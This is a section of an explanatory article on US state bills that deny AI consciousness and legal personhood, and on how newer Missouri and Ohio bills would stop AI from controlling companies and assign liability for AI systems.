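### States that have ruled it out

At least nine American state legislatures have introduced or passed bills declaring that AI can't be conscious, be a legal person or have moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Utah's law, one of the first to pass, stops courts and public bodies from recognising AI, bodies of water, land or plants as legal persons, Fox News reports. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has challenged the law, arguing that it breaches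 the separation of powers.

In April 2026 Tennessee's Senate voted 26 to 6, and its House 93 to 2, for a bill that excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. The Regulatory Review criticises these laws for having no expiry date and no process for reviewing the science. Supporters mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents.

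Denying AI personhood doesn't by itself prevent Bayern's method, because the company is the legal person and the program merely controls it. Newer bills are meant to close that gap. *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026) describes a Missouri Senate bill that would stop AI from owning property or serving as an officer, director or manager. The Ohio General Assembly's bill has similar bans, which would probably rule out the A-corp as well.

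The Ohio bill would also require owners to properly oversee any AI system that could reasonably affect people's welfare, property or safety. A parent company could be liable if it had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages. Whatever an AI system generates or manages would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation", but the bill doesn't specify which firm would have priority if a different one handled each. Once the parts firm has closed and its records are gone, the program's earnings would belong to whoever was responsible for it, but nobody could show who that was.
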